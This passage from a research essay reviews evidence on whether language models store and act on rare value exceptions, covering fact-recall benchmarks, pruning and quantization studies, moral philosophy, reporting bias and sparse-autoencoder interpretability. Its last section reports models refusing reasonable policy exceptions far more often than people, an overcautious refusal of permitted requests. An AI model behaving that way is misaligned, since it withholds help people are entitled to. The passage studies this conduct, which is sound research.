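A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, with a passage of about 100 words as a cue, but counts as known only after four successes out of four without a cue. This difference accounts for part of the gap between storage and recall. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65 per cent of its encoded facts. If only the two questions in the original direction had counted, the figure would have been 83 per cent, and the rate of recall failure would have fallen from 35 to 17 per cent. The threshold of 0.5 for encoding matters less. When Calderon and colleagues raised it as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

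The passage could also help a model guess, because it gives the subject, the period and often several related names. A model might combine these clues with general knowledge to infer an answer it had not stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding guessable answers and turning thinking off, but a network can make some inferences without writing anything down. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have stored a fact and still get it wrong on both encoding tasks.

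A harder problem is that the results can be explained without separating storage from recall. Suppose that each fact has a single strength in the network, which is lower for rare facts. The network would then recall nearly all the facts on a test with many cues, but mainly the strong ones on a test with few. The gap between popular and rare facts would be small on the first test and large on the second, as in these experiments. Superposition might explain these differences in strength. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, the directions of rarer features overlapped more with others, which made reading them less accurate. A long passage about the band might supply enough context to overcome that interference when a short question would not. If so, limited capacity could still cause failures of recall, and a behavioural test can't rule this out.

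The size of the encoding gap also depends on the measure. The gap between rare and popular facts is 5 percentage points for encoding and 21 for recall. But Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode 5.5 per cent of the rare facts and 0.5 per cent of the popular ones, so a rare fact was 11 times as likely to be missing. Among encoded facts, the model was only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare one directly as a popular one. Rarity therefore still strongly affects what the model stores, but it causes few failures overall because few facts of either kind are missing.

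### How rare the facts were

The facts in this benchmark were probably not very rare in training. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that even small models were likely to have encoded, and they chose Wikipedia because developers tend to prioritize it in training data. They also checked each question with a web search and discarded the fact if the search found several answers or showed that the question needed clarification. A search engine could therefore confirm the remaining facts, and many of them probably appear on several websites.

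Page views measure how many people read an article, which is only loosely related to how often its contents appear in training text. Calderon and colleagues call page views a reasonable but imperfect substitute, and expect a more direct measure to show stronger effects. Facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages may still be well above the threshold frequency for a very large model. An encoding rate of 95 to 98 per cent is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear in only two or three documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, reports that failures on low-frequency knowledge persist despite the gains from scale.

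Value exceptions probably fall on both sides of this line. Famous dilemmas are probably at least as well documented as the facts in the benchmark, but a conflict between two duties in an unusual trade might appear only in a few professional guidelines. The benchmark contains nothing comparable to such a case.

### From erasure to failed recall

These results make it less likely that the largest models miss an exception because it was erased, at least if the exception is about as well documented as an obscure Wikipedia subject. A model that leaves the medicine in the locked pharmacy has probably stored the principle that saving a life can justify taking property. It may fail to retrieve the principle because the situation doesn't resemble the texts it learned from.

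Adding capacity or training text makes sense if the model lacks the principle, but if the model has it and fails to recall it, the first things to try are giving the model time to think or training it on the same principle in many different settings. Calderon and colleagues suggest interventions of both kinds for facts, including training on questions and answers that a model generates from its own training text.

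Their results may overstate how well thinking would work for moral considerations. Every question in the benchmark specifies what to look for, so thinking only has to find the answer. In the pharmacy case, nobody asks whether anyone's life is at risk, and the consideration may never come up in the model's thinking. The multiple-choice results point to the same difficulty, since a model could pick the right verdict from a list and still not generate it when it has to propose an action.

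### Removing capacity after training

The second way to study a finished model is to reduce its capacity by compressing it, which developers routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero or removes whole layers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which rounds it to one of a small number of values. If rare considerations degrade first when capacity is short, compression might show it.

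Sara Hooker and colleagues studied compressed image classifiers, mainly in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) and *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). They found that compression hardly changed overall accuracy but caused disproportionately many errors on a small subset of images, which they named compression-identified exemplars. These were among the most difficult and atypical images, and pruning did the most harm to underrepresented features. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) describes the effect as a trade-off in which compressed models lose accuracy on some classes but keep their overall accuracy.

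One would expect this if pruning removes the weights that matter least to average performance, much as the toy models drop features that have little effect on the loss. A developer who looks only at average performance will think those weights were redundant.

### Rare facts in compressed language models

Language models don't seem to follow the same pattern, at least for facts. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They grouped questions from PopQA and a similar dataset by the popularity of their subjects. For each group, they measured retained knowledge as the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original model's.

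Mild compression, such as 4-bit quantization or removing 30 per cent of the weights, reduced popular and rare knowledge at similar rates. Stronger compression had less consistent effects, but overall the models lost a larger fraction of their popular knowledge than of their rare knowledge. They still answered questions about popular facts more accurately, because their accuracy on those facts had been about 30 percentage points higher before compression. For example, a model whose accuracy fell from 50 to 40 per cent on popular facts and from 20 to 18 per cent on rare ones would keep 80 per cent of its popular knowledge and 90 per cent of its rare knowledge.

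One possible reason is a selection effect. A model that answers only a fifth of the questions about obscure subjects probably gets the easiest ones right, including some it can guess from a name or a language. Those answers may survive compression better than ordinary memorized facts. Even so, the results are evidence against a simple rule that compression removes the rarest material first. Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models often stayed confident when they wrongly answered questions they used to get right, so a user would often have no warning of the loss.

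The damage depended heavily on the method. When Wu and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 26 to 2.3 per cent accuracy on PopQA, while Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B kept about 14 per cent. With 2-bit quantization, Llama scored 12.3 per cent under one method designed for very low precision and less than 2 per cent under the others.

### Ethics scores after compression

Several groups have tested moral judgement directly. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) examined pruned and quantized models, and Wu and colleagues cite it among the studies that found better fairness scores after moderate quantization. Later studies cover more models and methods.

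Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, scored models on collections of moral judgements and on choices between possible actions. The table gives their ethics scores for three models after pruning with Wanda, a method that ranks weights by their size and how active their inputs are. Unstructured pruning can remove weights anywhere, while the 4:8 pattern removes four of every eight neighbouring weights and the 2:4 pattern removes two of every four.

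| Model | Original | Unstructured | 4:8 pattern | 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 82.2% | 80.9% | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.2% |

The Qwen model's scores rose slightly with unstructured pruning and hardly fell with the strictest pattern, 2:4. Llama lost more than 20 percentage points with that pattern, and its final score is not far above guessing because the tests include many two-answer questions. The 2:4 and 4:8 patterns both remove half of the weights in the layers they prune, yet Llama lost about 15 points more with 2:4. The loss therefore depends on which weights the method may remove as well as on how many.

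Quantization did much less harm. At 4 bits, the ethics score of Qwen2.5-7B changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The score of the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, fell from 65.7 to 57.6 per cent with the AWQ method but rose to 69.3 per cent with the GPTQ method. With GPTQ, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 77.3 and 78.6 per cent at 8, 4 and 3 bits, compared with 77.5 per cent before compression. If models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, most of the precision that moderate quantization removes probably carried little information.

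von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, obtained similar results with a broader set of ethics tests, which also covered a model's awareness of its own role and limits. They report each score as a percentage of the original model's. After Wanda had removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, its ethics score was 89 per cent of the original with unstructured pruning and 72 per cent with the 2:4 pattern. SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones, gave 96 and 82 per cent. The three quantized versions of Llama kept between 96 and 100 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B kept at least 92 per cent with every pruning and quantization method.

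The same pruned models lost far more on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. With unstructured Wanda pruning, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77 to 19 per cent, while its ethics score fell by only a tenth. If acting on an exception requires a model to connect several considerations, as in the pharmacy case, a test of simple moral judgements may underestimate the damage from pruning. But the mathematics result also depends on the calibration data, the text that pruning methods use to decide which weights matter. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the default web text with reasoning problems, accuracy on the mathematics problems after SparseGPT pruning rose from 37 to 55 per cent. Calibration data thus have much the same role as importance in the toy models, and a developer could presumably protect rare moral cases by including them in the sample.

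Compression also affected ethics scores differently from safety scores, which measured things such as whether a model refused harmful requests. After unstructured Wanda pruning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 98 per cent of its ethics score but only 77 per cent of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of method and model, ethics scores tracked general performance, while safety scores were almost unrelated to it. A compressed model may therefore still judge correctly that an action is wrong but be more willing to help with it.

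Low-rank factorization more closely resembles the shortage of dimensions in the toy models. It replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, which limits the number of independent directions that the matrix can pass on. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) applied this method to LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B at several compression levels, then tested whether the models could classify actions in short everyday scenarios as wrong or not wrong. Accuracy fell when the prompt contained only the scenario, but partly recovered when it included a few worked examples. The examples would have contained little information about the new scenarios, so the compressed models had probably kept some moral knowledge that they could not use without help. However, the examples may also have made the task clearer, and the study counted only scenarios on which a model gave a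 definite answer.

### What average scores can hide

A model can lose the exceptions it learned without its ethics score falling, because those exceptions may make up only a small part of the test, and chance improvements on ordinary questions can hide the loss completely.

Compression often changes individual answers in ways that largely cancel out in the overall score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization changed between 5 and 13.6 per cent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. It also cites a study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, but the average bias score rose or fell by less than 2 per cent. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change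 as confident ones.

If models' answers are less certain on value exceptions than on ordinary cases, as they probably are, compression would change their answers on exceptions more often. But none of these studies sorted moral questions by whether a usual rule or an exception decided them. A changed answer also doesn't always mean that a consideration was lost, because a model that rates two answers almost equally can switch between them for trivial reasons. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) recommends comparing each item before and after compression and repeating the test with different random seeds to separate lasting changes from noise. A test for lost exceptions would need to do both.

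### Why a compressed model differs from a small one

The capacity argument concerns networks that were too small throughout training. Compressing a trained network is an imperfect substitute for training a small one, partly because most compression methods leave the width unchanged. A pruned or quantized layer usually produces an activation vector of the same length as before, but the weights that compute and use that vector are fewer or less precise. In terms of the toy models, this kind of compression disturbs the feature directions without reducing the number of dimensions they share.

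A compressed network also can't adapt unless it is trained further. In the toy models, training moved the other features when one of them became rarer, so the final arrangement suited both the width and the data. Pruning instead damages an arrangement that suited a larger network. Lin and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Llama-3.1-8B still had around 4 billion weights after pruning with the 2:4 pattern, and its ethics score was 59.6 per cent. The complete Llama-3.2-3B model, which has fewer weights, scored 82.9 per cent. A network with 4 billion weights clearly has room for what these tests measure, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the pruned model's low score.

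Von Rad and colleagues tested a model made by halving Llama-3.1-8B, mainly by reducing its width, and then training it to imitate the original. It kept 95 per cent of the original's score on knowledge tests but 86 per cent of its ethics score. The narrower network may have had less room for moral considerations, but the result does not distinguish this from two other possible explanations: the training text may have contained too few moral cases, or it may have failed to reproduce the effects of the original model's later safety training.

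The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen2.5-1.5B takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, slightly less than the 1 gigabyte of Qwen2.5-0.5B at 16 bits. Yet it scored 78.6 per cent on ethics with GPTQ, while the smaller model scored 65.7 per cent. The larger model had learned things that the smaller one had not, and it kept them after compression. In the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, small models also failed to learn facts that they had ample capacity to store. Compressing a large model tests whether it can retain a consideration with less capacity, but a model that was small from the start might never have learned it.

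## Whether value exceptions are built like rare features

The experiments described so far tested invented biographies, obscure facts and general ethics questions. How far their results apply to value exceptions depends on how a network represents an exception. It could have a feature for that kind of case, or it could combine features it needs for other purposes. It could also represent the decisive consideration well and lack only a link from it to its choice. A shortage of capacity would affect these three possibilities differently.

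### Three forms an exception could take

A dedicated feature for the pharmacy case would be active only when taking someone's property is the way to save a life. That happens ten times in the earlier set of 100,000 decisions about property. The toy models apply to such a feature almost directly. Training might drop it, or give it a direction so close to another feature's that the network confuses the two, and extra width might restore it. Earlier layers would also have to compute it from simpler features, and the theory of computing in superposition shows that this takes more width than storing it. A network that used a dedicated feature for every exception would need a great many of them, since fifty considerations can form 19,600 different groups of three.

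The network could instead combine its features for theft, medicine, children and danger of death. In the simplest version, it adds up the considerations and gives each possible action a score

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if consideration $i$ applies to the action and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that consideration. The network takes the action if the score is positive. Suppose that taking someone's property has a weight of $-1$ and preventing a death has a weight of 10. An ordinary theft scores $-1$ and taking the medicine scores 9, so the network gets the exception right without having stored it.

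The presence of danger alone doesn't justify an exception. If a thief takes a television while a child is dying in the next house, the situation contains a theft, a child and a danger of death, but taking the television saves nobody. The network must compute whether this particular action would prevent a death. It needs the same relation to follow a story about a rope, a fire extinguisher or a lifeboat, so ordinary text contains many training examples of it.

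Limited capacity affects a combination mainly through interference, because several features have to be active at once and each can disturb the reading of the others. With the weights above, the reading of "would prevent a death" would have to fall from 1 to below 0.1 before the verdict changed. If the decisive consideration had a weight of only 1.2, a fall to 0.83 would change it. Grave exceptions represented as combinations are therefore quite robust as long as the network has learned a large weight for them, but a little interference can change the verdict in close calls.

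The remaining possibility is that the network represents the danger and the rescue accurately, but nothing connects them to its choice about property. In the formula, the weight of preventing a death is then zero. Extra width would not help much, because the network already has the feature. It needs a small change to its weights, and training makes that change only if enough examples reward it.

The number of examples that train the link depends on how widely the network shares it. If the network learns a separate link for property decisions, only ten of the 100,000 cases train it. If it uses one link for every decision in which someone's life is at stake, other cases train that link too, such as speeding to hospital, smashing a car window to free a child or interrupting a meeting to report a fire. The pharmacy case would then be an exception to the property rule but an ordinary example of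 a much more common pattern.

### Ross, Dancy and the cost of storing exceptions

Philosophers disagree about whether moral exceptions follow from general considerations, and the answer bears on how much a network would have to store. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, W. D. Ross thinks someone can be right to break a promise in order to relieve another person's distress, even if breaking it does no more good than keeping it, because relieving distress may be "more of a duty" in the circumstances. He calls such considerations prima facie duties. Each one always counts for or against an action, but others can outweigh it.

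Ross's list is short. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), it includes duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice and beneficence. He derives other duties from these, such as a citizen's duty to obey the law, which he traces to gratitude for what the state provides, an implicit promise made by staying in the country, and the good that laws do.

On this view, the pharmacy exception does not need its own entry on the list. The owner's claim and the child's need are both on the list or follow from it, and the verdict depends on which is stronger. A network that had learned from other cases how much each counts could decide the pharmacy case without having seen it. The same weights would handle exceptions to exceptions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes as not unusual. If another patient will die without the same dose,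 taking the medicine would cause a death as well as prevent one. The death it causes adds a weight of $-10$, which brings the score from 9 back to $-1$.

The formula goes further than Ross does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he did not think it useful to look for principles without exceptions about what a person should do overall. In his theory, each duty always counts in the same direction, but how strongly it counts in a particular case is left to judgement. A network would have to learn that judgement too, so exceptions would take little capacity to store only if the strengths varied in a fairly regular way.

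Jonathan Dancy denies even that a consideration always counts in the same direction. His view, particularism, is that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. He supports it with holism, the claim that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way. If the bearing of every consideration could change in this way, what a network had learned about weighing a life against a speed limit or a promise might be no help in weighing a life against a pharmacist's property.

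The two views differ greatly in how much a network would have to store. With 50 considerations, each present or absent, there are $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) possible situations. A network that weighs the considerations as in the formula needs 50 numbers. If every situation had its own unrelated verdict, the network would need one bit for each, about 560 times what a trillion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. No training set could contain that many cases either. A model could then learn an exception only by seeing it often enough in training, as with the birth dates in the biography experiments.

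Holism does not imply anything this extreme. If each consideration's weight can change depending on which one other consideration is present, the network needs 1,225 more numbers, one for each pair. Including every group of three adds another 19,600, which is still very few for a language model. So even if Dancy is right that how a consideration counts varies with context, a network can store this variation in little space as long as it follows a compact pattern, such as "a joke counts against you if your listener is grieving". The real threat to compression is what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls principled particularism, the view that some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all.

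Even then, people seem to judge new cases fairly well after a limited number of experiences. Whatever they learn must fit into a brain, so a network could presumably learn something similar from examples, even if nobody could state it as a rule. Particularists often compare moral judgement to perception, which neural networks have learned without explicit rules.

In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, by Cullity and Holton, Garrett Cullity defends a middle position, that some considerations always count in the same direction and others do not. Danger to life may be in the first group and funniness in the second. If so, a network short of capacity or data might learn a fixed weight for every consideration, get most decisions right, and fail mainly where the context changes how a consideration counts. It would then lose some exceptions, but probably not the one in the pharmacy case.

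### People write about unusual cases

The toy models' rare features also differ from value exceptions in what determines how often they appear in training. In a toy model, the experimenter sets each feature's frequency. A language model learns from text, so how often a value exception appears in its training depends on what people choose to write about.

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call the resulting mismatch reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, although everyone breathes constantly and very few people commit murder. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". Their comparison of vehicle crashes, in this table, shows how large the distortion can be. The last column divides mentions by the number of crashes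 in the United States in 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include fictional crashes and crashes from other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows. By this rough measure, a plane crash got about 18,000 times as much attention in web text as a car crash.

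Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that people trying to communicate leave out what their readers already expect and give more information about things they value. News organizations seem to follow a similar pattern. In *What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) model an outlet that is more likely to report an event the more it differs from what the audience expected, and they find that this kind of rule fits US television news well. A theft that saves a child's life is both unexpected and important, so writers probably give it far more attention than its share of real decisions about property would suggest, and rarely mention customers who leave a pharmacy without stealing anything.

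The parts of the exception are even more common. "Murdered" alone made up nearly three millionths of the words in this web text. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, 70M models began to recall a biography when it made up about 0.8 to 0.9 millionths of their training text. The comparison is loose, because a biography contains several arbitrary facts and "murdered" is a single word, but it suggests that even very small models are trained on enough text about death to represent it. Predicting the next word in news reports, novels and medical advice also requires the concept, so dropping it would raise the loss on all of these.

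Reporting bias may even push models towards the opposite error. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared the scores that three early language models gave various actions with how often those actions occur. The models exaggerated how often rare events such as dying happen, sometimes more than the web text did. When one model continued a story about a man who received a parking ticket, it had him arrested. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that the excess of unlikely events in text may be one reason models give likely and unlikely events similar probabilities. A system that made this kind of error about values would see emergencies where there are none and take property too readily.

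Larger models seem less prone to some of these errors. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models including GPT-3 and PaLM on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome at least some kinds of reporting bias.

None of these studies counted moral exceptions. Texts about a famous dilemma also often argue for both sides, so a model trained on thousands of them will have learned that the child's danger is relevant but may not have learned a clear verdict. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that exceptions are generally as rare in text as they are in life.

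### Considerations that text leaves out

Reporting bias can also make a consideration rarer. Gordon and Van Durme found 18.9 million mentions of people's heads and only 47,000 of their spleens, although nearly everyone has one of each. A spleen rarely matters to a story unless it ruptures, and then it may matter more than anything else. Some value considerations are probably like this. For example, few people outside a hospital laboratory have a reason to discuss what a technician owes a patient whose sample reveals something nobody asked about.

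Gordon and Van Durme suggest two more reasons why facts go unstated. Writers leave out unusual facts that seem trivial, and they hardly ever state what everyone learns before learning to read, such as that solid objects cannot pass through each other. A moral counterpart might be that a sleeping person's silence is not consent. A consideration can therefore be rare in text because it is obscure or because it is too obvious to mention.

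Obvious considerations still leave traces in text. Gordon and Van Durme point out that readers can infer from "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" that crashes usually hurt people. Similarly, "He took the boat without asking, but nobody blamed him, because the boy was drowning" implies both a rule about property and an exception to it. But a model has to be able to learn from such sentences. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences like these to a test of cause and effect, the early models usually did slightly worse, apparently because they handled negation badly. Current models handle language far better, so they can probably learn more from them.

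The comparison with rare features holds better for obscure considerations. If only a few documents mention a consideration and it does not follow from anything more common, a model needs to store it separately, and the threshold frequency applies. A familiar consideration in an unfamiliar setting may not need separate storage. The technician's problem, for example, involves privacy, health and consent, which are all common, so a model might work it out from them.

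### From knowing a consideration to acting on it

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In post-training, a much smaller set of examples and ratings shapes how it acts as an assistant, including which requests it refuses. The model gets most of its concepts from pretraining, but how a consideration affects the assistant's own conduct may depend heavily on post-training.

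Exceptions may be hardest to learn in post-training. Suppose that 2,000 post-training examples involve other people's property, and that exceptions are as rare as in the earlier set, once in 10,000 decisions. The expected number of exceptions is 0.2, and the chance that the examples contain none is about 82 per cent. If there are none, every example fits both the rule "never take other people's property" and the rule "never take it unless that is the only way to save a life".

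Training a wider network on the same 2,000 examples would provide no more evidence for the second rule. The resulting behaviour could look exactly like a feature lost through limited capacity, but the cause would be that training never distinguished the two rules. Size could help indirectly if a larger pretrained model better understood why the property rule exists and therefore applied it more sensibly to new cases.

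What the model learns from ambiguous examples depends partly on what it has already learned. Training's known bias towards simple solutions, which Ngo mentions, might favour the rule without an exception. But pretraining has already exposed the model to many stories in which people are right to break rules in an emergency. If post-training mostly adjusts judgements the model can already make, the smallest adjustment may well leave the exception in place. If it builds new habits that bypass those judgements, the model has to learn the exception from the 2,000 examples. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by including exceptions in the training examples much more often than they occur in life.

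### Shared machinery for moral and other judgements

The argument that exceptions need little extra capacity relies on a network using the same links in many kinds of judgement. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) provides evidence on whether networks do this from the internals of 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its opening example is the phrase "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong".

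They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the expected results. Of the 227 pairs in the final set, 80 differed in a moral standard, 107 in some other norm (prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence), and 40 in how good a thing or situation is. They measured the model's judgement of a phrase as the total probability it gave to 14 positive words, such as "right", minus the total for 14 negative ones.

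They then looked for the components that produce these judgements. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Liga and colleagues ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how far the judgement moved. If $e_{ih}$ is the size of this effect for pair $i$ and head $h$, the head's share is

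$$\frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}.$$

In each model, they had used a separate set of moral pairs to choose the ten heads that stood out most on moral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads were not specifically moral. Their share on moral pairs divided by their share on pairs about other norms averaged 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling these heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms.

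Liga and colleagues also tested the same ten heads on sentences they had not written. They used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public test of moral judgement, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. Disabling the ten heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the models' scores for the two groups, depending on the prompt. Disabling ten heads chosen at random removed 1 to 3 per cent.

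The models nevertheless distinguished between the kinds of norm. When completing "is a matter of", they gave the human raters' chosen standard the highest probability for 81 to 92 per cent of the phrases. This information affected the moral judgement only a little. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words from the activation vector, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of these models, this weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 per cent and had less effect, or none, on the other pairs.

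These results support the idea that exceptions can use the same components as ordinary judgements. If a model judges theft, rudeness and carelessness through largely the same heads, every ordinary judgement helps to train the heads that an unusual moral judgement will use. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads were also just as involved in pairs where something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. A child's danger and the wrongness of theft may therefore feed into a common evaluation, which is roughly what the weighted sum requires.

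But Liga and colleagues did not vary how often anything appeared in training, so they cannot show whether rare considerations reach this shared machinery as reliably as common ones. Their pairs also avoid the conflict between considerations that defines a value exception. One phrase in each pair is clearly better, and they rejected 15 pairs, mostly because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. A model could judge all the pairs about crying children and raffles correctly and still fail to put the child's life above the owner's property. The results also don't show what the heads compute or where the network resolves a conflict between two considerations.

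Seven of the models were instruction-tuned versions of the other seven, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions. For each pair, Liga and colleagues compared how the effect was divided among all the heads before and after this post-training. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.97 on the original moral pairs, so most of the existing mechanism had remained, although the effects became up to 48 per cent smaller in some of the smaller models. This favours the idea that an assistant's moral judgements come from pretraining, at least when it completes a sentence.

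The results may differ for conduct. The tuned models received plain text without the format of a conversation, and the judgements came from words such as "right" and "wrong". When the models instead had to choose between two options, disabling the ten heads had more effect than disabling any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. Some models may therefore make choices partly through other components, and a link that works when a model gives a verdict might be missing when it makes a choice.

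### Why a missing dictionary feature proves little

The most direct way to check whether a model has dropped a feature would be to list everything it represents and look for the exception. The usual tool for making such lists is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the model's activation vectors. It approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of those directions.

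In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three such dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Training minimized the error in reconstructing the activation vectors plus a penalty for using too many entries. This creates much the same trade-off as in a toy model with too few dimensions. An entry for a rare concept reduces the average error only slightly, so a dictionary with a limited number of entries mostly covers common concepts. The dictionary can therefore miss a feature that the language model represents.

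Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London and many of the streets, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They then examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The more often a concept appeared in text, the more likely it was to have its own feature, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

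A concept had an even chance of inclusion when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working entries, because the other 65 per cent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A concept therefore needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of inclusion. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working entries.

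Suppose texts mention theft to save a life once in every 100 million tokens. The largest dictionary would probably have no feature for it, since it had only about an eighth of the entries needed. Yet a training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain 150,000 mentions, which should be plenty for a large model to learn from. The exceptions whose survival is most in doubt are much rarer, so a dictionary of this size could not show whether they survive.

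A feature for an exception may also be missing because the model represents the exception as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Features for theft, medicine and a dying child could identify the pharmacy case in the same way. How finely concepts are divided also depends on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even if a large enough dictionary had a feature for justified theft, the model might not use it as a single unit.

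The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also matter. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent could be unexplained. Liga and colleagues measured this for moral judgements with 14 dictionaries from seven of their models. On the original pairs, the dictionaries explained a median of only 4 per cent of the difference between a model's activation vectors for the better and worse phrases. Yet the models clearly distinguished the phrases, because their answers changed. Many of the features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt, even when it followed a phrase about a harvest.

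Finding a feature is stronger evidence than failing to find one, but it is still limited. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and for conflicts between principles in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies differs from telling them. To learn whether a consideration affects a model's choices, researchers have to change the feature or the situation and see whether the choices change.

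## Whether models act on rarely decisive considerations

Researchers can test directly whether a consideration affects a model's choices by describing a situation in which that consideration should override a rule and recording what the model does. In the tests closest to the pharmacy case, language models followed rules that most people would have broken, and a little further training made them much more flexible.

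### Exceptions to a stated policy

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) used ten scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to depart from it. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Each scenario had six versions that differed in one detail, such as the state of the shirt. The researchers asked 303 US adults to decide one randomly chosen version of every scenario, which gave about 50 answers per version. They gave the same 60 prompts to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

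People often granted the exception. About 73 per cent would take back the torn shirt, 92 per cent would buy flour for a friend's birthday cake at one cent over the friend's limit, and 83 per cent would run a red light on an empty road to help someone who had fainted. Their answers also depended on the size of the violation. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a pizza shop's delivery area, 91 per cent refused to deliver, but 60 per cent agreed when the customer lived a hundredth of a mile outside it.

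The models refused almost everything. People refused significantly less often than the OpenAI models in all 60 versions, the Claude models in 58, the Llama models in 55 and the Gemini models in 48. Across models, answers were most flexible for the red light and the shirt. The red light scenario is the most like the pharmacy case because someone's safety is at stake. The overall refusal rates may therefore exaggerate how strict these models would be about a grave exception.

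Prompting changed the results little. GPT-4o still refused to buy flour at $10.01 when told to decide as a consequentialist, on the grounds that the friend might be upset. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason in steps reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and the participants' from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Even o1, which reasons before it answers, was much stricter than the participants.

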